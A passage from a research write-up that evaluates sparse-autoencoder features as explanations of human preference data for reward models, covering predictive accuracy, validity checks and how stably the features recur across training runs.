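AUC measures how much the features capture. It is the chance that a prediction ranks a random pair in which the rater chose A above a random pair in which the rater chose B, so guessing gives 0.5. The features average 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data averages 0.766. Averaged over datasets, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement that the full embeddings allow. Their share of the reward model's improvement is 93% on LMArena but only 30%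 on HH-RLHF. The features therefore miss most of what reward models learn from HH-RLHF. This could include effects of single words, because deleting a word such as "actually" probably changes the embedding of a whole response very little.

Several checks support the features as descriptions of the data. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for random inactive ones. Three outside researchers rated 47 predictive features, and by their median ratings all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. In the most convincing check, reversing the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so these pairs clearly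 affect what a reward model learns.

An effect that fails to replicate in another dataset may still be real, because the raters and conversations differ. For example, flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF, and both effects could be real.

### Do the features recur?

Grouping adds variation if another training run would produce different groups. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same internal activations of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had one pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%. With ten times as much training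 data, that last share was still about 8%.

Unstable features mostly respond to punctuation, formatting and fragments of words, while stable ones range from single words and groups of synonyms to broader concepts. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable features. A convincing description doesn't guarantee stability, since even autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced features that scored well on automatic interpretation.

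As a group, the unstable features span much the same directions in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides a shared region into features differently, much as retrained reward models can split credit differently between "delve" and "intricate". The combined effect of a region may therefore be reproducible even when the effects of its individual features aren't.

The amount of training data also affects how many features recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as recurring only if the weights that detect it and the weights that reconstruct the input from it both matched those of the same feature in the other run, each with a similarity above 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight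 Regularization* (2026) uses the same strict criterion. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features recurred with five million tokens and 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference, so good reconstruction is no evidence that individual features will recur.

These results come from autoencoders with 16,000 or more features, and one with only 32 features may well be more stable. In the 2026 version of their paper, Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF with different seeds and matched the features by their descriptions. They print five matched pairs and conclude that a feature generally has a very similar counterpart, but they don't report how often features recur. Every feature has a nearest match, and a similar one is easy to find when several features concern refusals or clarifying questions. One of the five pairs matches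 a feature for questioning the user's motives with a feature for asking questions or expressing confusion. They also don't compare the matched features' effects on the labels.

A researcher can avoid much of this problem by using the autoencoder only to propose features. Once a feature has a written description, a language model can judge which response in each fresh pair fits it better, and the regression can use those judgements. A new seed could then change which features the researcher considers, but not the definition of a feature already written down. Movva and colleagues used this method with 10,000 pairs per dataset to compare preferences across datasets.
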